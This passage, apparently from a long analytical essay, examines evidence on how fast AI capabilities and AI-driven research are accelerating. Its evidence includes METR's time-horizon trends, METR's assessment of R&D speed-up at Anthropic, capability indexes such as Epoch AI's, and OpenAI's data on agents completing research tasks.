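The implied 50% horizon doubled every five months, somewhat slower than the 3.6 months reported for METR's tasks. The 80% horizon barely changed, which fits Naam's finding of slow growth at that success rate. The 80% estimate is less reliable, because both of its values are far shorter than the shortest tasks in the data.

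The falling slope is the sign Lifland said to look for. It might mean that agents have become better at sustained work, but a change in the mix of tasks could also explain it. OpenAI reports that agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% of those that involved launching them and 25% of those that involved writing code for running models. Monitoring a run can take a person many hours without being difficult. If researchers gave their agents more of this work in October than in March, success on the longer tasks would rise without any improvement in planning or judgment.

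Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who has studied how AI is evaluated, told MIT Technology Review that he welcomed METR's more creative tasks and wasn't surprised that models fell short on them. He thought a fuller understanding would take much more work. For the time-horizon series, that work would include timing people on at least some of the week-long tasks and giving the same judgment tasks to several generations of models to estimate a slope for those tasks too.

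## Signs of acceleration outside the time-horizon series

METR's chart can't show whether AI systems are speeding up AI research, a feedback loop that could keep shortening doubling times. More direct evidence includes a review of Anthropic's internal records, indexes that combine many benchmarks, and OpenAI's figures on how often its agents finish real research tasks.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

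The most detailed evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on November 5. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, the equivalent of about two and a half people working full-time. They held about 15 interviews and studied internal records of benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models, which it used mostly to analyze the data.

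METR sent Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. Anthropic could remove anything that was not already public, and it cut most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. In a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that this makes METR's work harder to check. Even the full report might not settle the matter, because much of the removed evidence has several plausible interpretations and METR's staff disagreed about it.

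The main remaining public evidence is the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Both indexes use item-response theory, the method Nguyen and Fithian applied to METR's tasks, so a model can get a score after taking only some of the tests. According to hugobowne's guide *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, Anthropic's version covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them private. Few results link the private tests to Epoch AI's public ones, so scores on the two indexes are not directly comparable. Analysts look for a change of pace by fitting two straight lines that meet at a kink and dividing the later slope by the earlier one.

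METR estimated that scores for Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. METR's overall estimate, which also draws on the hidden evidence, is about twice the historical rate, with a range from 1.3 to 3. It applies to well-specified tasks and uses March 2024 to October 2025 as the historical period.

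The ratio fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. Either the scores of Anthropic's earlier models are too low, which exaggerates its recent growth, or Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. A model from any company can set the record time horizon, so 1.4 is probably the better guide to METR's trend line, unless benchmark tuning inflates the rivals' scores.

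Anthropic had set itself a warning threshold of two years of progress in one year, a speed-up of 2. Its public report in August put the speed-up below that, but Rodriguez reports in *AI is now building AI twice as fast* that METR calculated 1.97 from Anthropic's private numbers. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the models of mid-July had already crossed the threshold. Anthropic has since stated in its stock market listing filing that it has crossed the threshold.

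### How much of the speed-up came from AI

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speed-up. A hiring spree, new data or a research breakthrough might have started it, but METR doubted that any of these could have kept it going for a year. METR guessed that AI causes about 80% of the current acceleration, but it was very unsure of this figure and thought that other causes probably played a large part in late 2025.

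The 80% applies to the extra speed. If progress is 1.9 times as fast, the extra is 0.9, and 80% of that is 0.72. The AI Futures Project therefore calculated that AI alone makes progress about 1.7 times as fast. Applying the same share to METR's outer values of 1.3 and 3 gives 1.2 and 2.6.

In informal polls, Anthropic employees with access to the strongest internal model reported far larger effects. They estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive, double what they had reported a few months earlier. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, because people put little effort into their answers and one person's gain doesn't translate into the same gain for the company.

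Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* estimates that staff working four times as fast would make AI progress only about 1.75 times as fast, because they would still share the same computing power for experiments. If the relation is a power law, staff working twelve times as fast would make progress 2.7 times as fast, well above METR's estimate for Anthropic. For AI to make progress 1.7 times as fast, staff would have to work a little under four times as fast.

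Kwa (2026) estimated the effect of coding agents on researchers' output from Anthropic's report that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. If the newer code was as good as the old and no more verbose, every economic model he tried implied that coding agents had more than doubled a researcher's total output. Others at METR disagreed with his assumptions. By Redwood's relation, a doubling would make progress about 1.3 times as fast, so his lower bound is compatible with the bottom of METR's range.

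There is also a dispute over what counts as a cause. The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano found that faster growth in spending and other inputs seems to explain much of the acceleration, though their analysis left AI's share open. METR excluded only the growth of training compute, but companies also spend heavily on running agents. Counting that spending as an input attributes less of the speed-up to AI than counting the agents' work as AI's contribution, even with the same data.

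### Why unreleased models matter

METR's analysis included three unreleased Anthropic models, code-named Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. Their training finished between July and October 2026, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz argued that these models rule out an explanation that the public models alone would allow, that Claude Mythos Preview was a single step up and the pace was otherwise unchanged. METR's ratio was higher than the 1.7 Anthropic had reported in the technical document for its Haiku 5.5 model because METR included the three unreleased models.

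A jump at Mythos could still explain part of the slope. The philosopher Toby Ord pointed out that Mythos came from a much larger training run, which usually brings a one-off gain. After allowing for that gain, he estimated from the scores that progress was about 1.4 times as fast as before. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart in several ways and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one also fit quite well.

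Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replied to Ord that the benchmark scores were not METR's main reason for its conclusion, only the part of its evidence that Anthropic had left unredacted. This fairly describes how METR reached its view, but outsiders have to trust evidence they can't see. The economist Karthik Tadepalli provided some independent support. He used public data to check the comparison between Anthropic and other companies, expecting to cast doubt on METR's result, and came away convinced.

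The time-horizon results that Kinniment and colleagues published in November cover only public models, so they might not show a speed-up inside the companies. The delay before release would have to grow to hide one, because with a constant delay the public trend would lag the internal trend but rise just as steeply. For example, if internal horizons doubled every 2.1 months while the delay grew from one month to four over a year, the public series would include only nine months of internal progress for that year, and its doubling time would be 2.8 months.

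Part of the chart suggests that the delay was short. Two internal models were 1.6 to 1.7 points above public models with the same date. The new trend on METR's chart is about 29 points a year, so dprkay calculated that this gap is about three weeks of progress. Model 4 was further ahead.

### What the speed-up would mean for time horizons

The next table converts the estimates into doubling times. It assumes that horizons doubled every four months before the speed-up and that their growth rate then rose by the same factor as the growth rate of the index.

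| Estimate of the speed-up | Factor | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest result among METR's alternative analyses | 1.1 | 3.6 months |
| Lower end of METR's overall range | 1.3 | 3.1 months |
| All developers' models (METR), or allowing for a Mythos jump (Ord) | 1.4 | 2.9 months |
| Mythos jump plus a steeper slope (dprkay) | 1.63 | 2.5 months |
| METR's estimate for Anthropic's index | 1.9 | 2.1 months |
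| Upper end of METR's overall range | 3 | 1.3 months |

Under AI 2027's 10% rule, the doubling time falls by 0.1 months per month, from 4.5 months in March 2025 to about 2.6 months in October 2026. The central estimate for Anthropic is slightly ahead of that curve, but the public horizon series, with a reported doubling time of 3.6 months, matches only the lowest row.

Public time horizons provide a rough test of a 2.1-month doubling time. At that rate, they would have grown from 12 hours when Claude Opus 4.6 came out in February 2026 to about 117 hours, or nearly three working weeks, by early September. Starting from Opus 4.6's shorter horizon on unpublished tasks gives 70 hours. Both figures are longer than the tasks of about one working week that METR found GPT-6 Astra and other recent models could do. The test is evidence against a 2.1-month doubling time for public horizons, but it provides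 little evidence about Anthropic's internal models, because Astra is an OpenAI model and most of the human times for its tasks are estimates.

The assumption that horizons speed up as much as the index is also doubtful. Epoch AI found that its public index began rising 90% faster in April 2024, whereas METR's time horizon began growing only 40% faster that October. If horizons responded to Anthropic's speed-up in the same proportion, a 1.9-fold speed-up in the index would mean a 1.4-fold speed-up in horizon growth, and horizons would double every 2.9 months.

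### One rise in speed or a continuing one

A straight-line rise in the index corresponds roughly to exponential growth in time horizons, so METR's kink alone suggests a switch to faster exponential growth. The two-line fit can't show whether the slope kept rising after the kink, because it averages the slope over the whole year.

It would be hard to tell from a single model's score whether Anthropic's speed jumped in October 2025 or rose steadily over the following year. Suppose it either jumped to 1.9 times the old rate and stayed there, or rose evenly from the old rate to 2.8 times that rate, which also averages 1.9. Both paths end the year at the same score. They are furthest apart halfway through, when the constant path is ahead by 0.225 years of progress at the old rate, or 3.4 points at about 15 points a year. Epoch AI's interval for Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 154, runs from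 151.5 to 158.4, so the error on a single model is about as large as that gap.

Other signs suggest that progress is still speeding up. METR reported that some growth rates had recently increased further, and that AI working fully autonomously might soon contribute more to the research. By Anthropic's own count, Claude led almost none of the company's research work early in the year and about a quarter of it by August, under human supervision. METR found no bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data likely to stop progress over the next 12 months, but it wasn't confident, and its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment.

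Lifland and colleagues estimated what a continuing rise would imply. In the simulated futures where AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 in November 2026, the median date for a superhuman AI researcher was February 2027. The date moved later when they also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May, because AI's contribution then grew more slowly than in most of the futures selected on the November figure alone. Before METR's assessment, even the group's most aggressive forecast gave less than a 4% chance of a 1.7 speed-up by November.

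An outcome so unlikely under a model is a reason to doubt both the model and the measurement. The group mostly revised the model. Someone who trusted the old forecast more would put more weight on the lower half of METR's range, where AI's contribution is closer to 1.2.

### The public indexes

Epoch AI's public index shows no second acceleration so far. Its best score has risen by about 14 to 15 points a year since 2024. OpenAI's own version has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, compared with 14 for Epoch AI's since late 2024, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site ixbt.com.

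In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam gives a rule of thumb for converting points on Epoch AI's index into time horizons. Among the models METR has measured, about five points corresponded to one doubling of the 80% horizon.

| Index and period | Points per year | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, since late 2024 | 14 | 4.3 months |
| OpenAI's version, since August 2025 | 16.4 | 3.7 months |
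| Anthropic's version, before October 2025 | about 15 | 3.9 months |
| Anthropic's version, since October 2025 | about 29 | 2.1 months |

The values in the first three rows are close to one another and to METR's 3.6 months. The two rows for Anthropic are less certain, because the rule comes from Epoch AI's scale and Anthropic's scale may differ. Even so, the main question left by the table is why one company's internal index sped up and the others hardly did.

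The mix of tests in each index could be part of the explanation. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd suggested that Anthropic's index contains more agentic coding and Epoch AI's more mathematics. METR noted that mathematics scores have not sped up much, even though AI has begun to solve problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades. An index that relies heavily on mathematics tests could fail to show a real acceleration, while one dominated by coding could make an acceleration look more general than it is.

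OpenAI's index may also lag behind a recent rise in agent use, because a stronger model has to be in use for some time before it affects the next one. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports that each researcher's agents worked the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour days per calendar day in October, 11 times as much as in May. OpenAI's index was rising only 17% faster than Epoch AI's. In September, OpenAI warned that overall progress probably would not keep pace with its measures of activity.

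Revenue growth has sped up more than the public indexes. Todd calculated that the combined revenue of the leading companies, excluding Google, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025, and at an annual rate of eightfold in 2026 up to the time he wrote. But OpenAI and Anthropic had each been growing at a fairly steady rate, three- to fourfold a year for OpenAI and tenfold for Anthropic. The combined growth rate rose towards tenfold as Anthropic became a larger part of the total.

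Combined revenue can grow superexponentially even if each company grows at a constant rate. If one company earns 9 and grows 3.5-fold a year while another earns 1 and grows tenfold, their combined revenue grows 4.2-fold in the first year, 5.1-fold in the second and 6.6-fold in the third, and its annual growth eventually approaches tenfold. Record time horizons work a little differently, because only the leader counts. If a company whose models improve faster overtakes the leader, the record line on a logarithmic scale bends upward once and then stays straight.

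The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests leading models, estimates how long a hacking task AI agents can complete, as METR does for software. Its estimates of the doubling time have fallen, and by May 2026 the newest models were above its earlier trend. The institute's tasks are independent of METR's, so errors in METR's human times can't explain the change. But an agent either breaks in or doesn't, so hacking tasks are easy to score and suit reinforcement learning. The results therefore can't show whether AI sped up its own development or companies trained models harder on this kind of work.

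### Real research tasks at OpenAI

OpenAI's figures are the best public evidence on messier work. From March to October 2026, its agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on two- to four-hour tasks and from 13% to 35% on four- to eight-hour tasks, which implies that their 50% time horizon doubled about every five months. Figures from only two dates can't show whether that pace changed between them.

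The gains were uneven. Agents succeeded on 72% of technical questions but only 29% of tasks that involved building environments to train or test models. Between August and October, they succeeded on 69% of communication tasks, 58% of analysis tasks and 43% of research infrastructure tasks, according to TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reported that more than half of the successful four- to eight-hour tasks in OpenAI's September data needed at least one human intervention.

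In a survey of 101 OpenAI researchers, the median answer was that they would give up 40% of their team or 30% of their computing power for three months to keep access to the best coding agents. Yet they credited people with nearly all the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra. Some researchers who worked on the initial training of GPT-6.2 Astra, released on November 18, described developing ideas with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One said the main idea was his own but had worked well only after Codex suggested a change.

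Agents may speed up the research that improves them, but people still choose what to try. If agents only run experiments faster, the speed-up is limited by how quickly people can supply and judge ideas, so progress would rise to a new pace and stay there. Continued acceleration would be easier to explain if agents also began to supply the ideas. One researcher told OpenAI he had no confidence that people would keep their advantage for long.

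### Naam's argument that real work is falling behind

Naam argues from company data that the well-known charts greatly overstate what AI can do. Epoch AI's index would predict 80% horizons of roughly nine hours at OpenAI and six hours at Google, which are 33 and 41 times his figures of 16 and nine minutes. He calculates that the original AI 2027 scenario is too high by a factor of more than 100.

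Part of Naam's explanation is that benchmark designers choose tasks that a program can score, which excludes much of the ambiguity of real work. He allowed for the possibility that researchers had given agents unclear or unsolvable tasks, and for errors in the agents' tools, so his figure of 16 minutes for OpenAI is higher than the company's own.

A fixed gap would matter much less than a growing one. A 100-fold gap is 6.6 doublings, so if horizons on real work doubled every 3.6 months, they would reach today's forecast level in about two years. Naam makes the stronger claim that the gap widens every month. The horizons fitted earlier to OpenAI's figures doubled every five months at 50% success, but at 80% they rose only from 13 to 16 minutes in seven months. If METR's measure doubles every 3.6 months, the gap would roughly double in a year at 50% success and grow about sevenfold at 80%.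 The 80% values are extrapolated from much longer tasks, so the evidence for a rapidly growing gap is the less reliable of the two.

Some of the gap comes from whose time is measured. METR times newcomers, who took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers on a few tasks from its own code. If OpenAI's estimates describe its own experienced staff, a 16-minute task might take a newcomer between 80 minutes and about five hours. Naam acknowledges that the difference could be tenfold but replies that his gaps are larger. A tenfold correction shrinks his 33-fold and 41-fold gaps to 3.3-fold and 4.1-fold, which is six or seven months of progress at METR's reported pace. The difference in experience would explain why real work is at a lower level, but not a widening gap.

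Another reply is that researchers delegate harder tasks as the agents improve. Success on those tasks would then rise more slowly than the agents' ability, and the gap would seem to grow even if it were constant. OpenAI has warned that changes in what its staff delegate could affect the results, but its concern was that part of the improvement might not be real. Both are possible, because researchers could give the agents harder problems or more of the routine work the agents do well.

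Even a modest shift in the mix of tasks could have a large effect on the overall success rate. Agents succeeded on 79% of monitoring tasks and 25% of tasks that involved writing code for running models. If researchers delegated equal numbers of each, the overall rate would be 52%. If only a quarter were monitoring tasks, it would be 38.5%. That 13.5-point difference, with no change in the agents, is more than half the rise that OpenAI reported for either length of task. Grouping the tasks by length removes only some of this effect, since monitoring a run and writing difficult code can both take six hours.

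METR noted that its index may overstate the speed-up on broader work because it measures tasks that are easy to check, which is close to Naam's objection. But METR also saw evidence that the index had sometimes understated growth in real-world effects. Results from tasks that staff choose themselves are a poor test of either possibility. If OpenAI gave October's agents a sample of the tasks from March, it could separate the improvement in the agents from the change in the tasks they were given.
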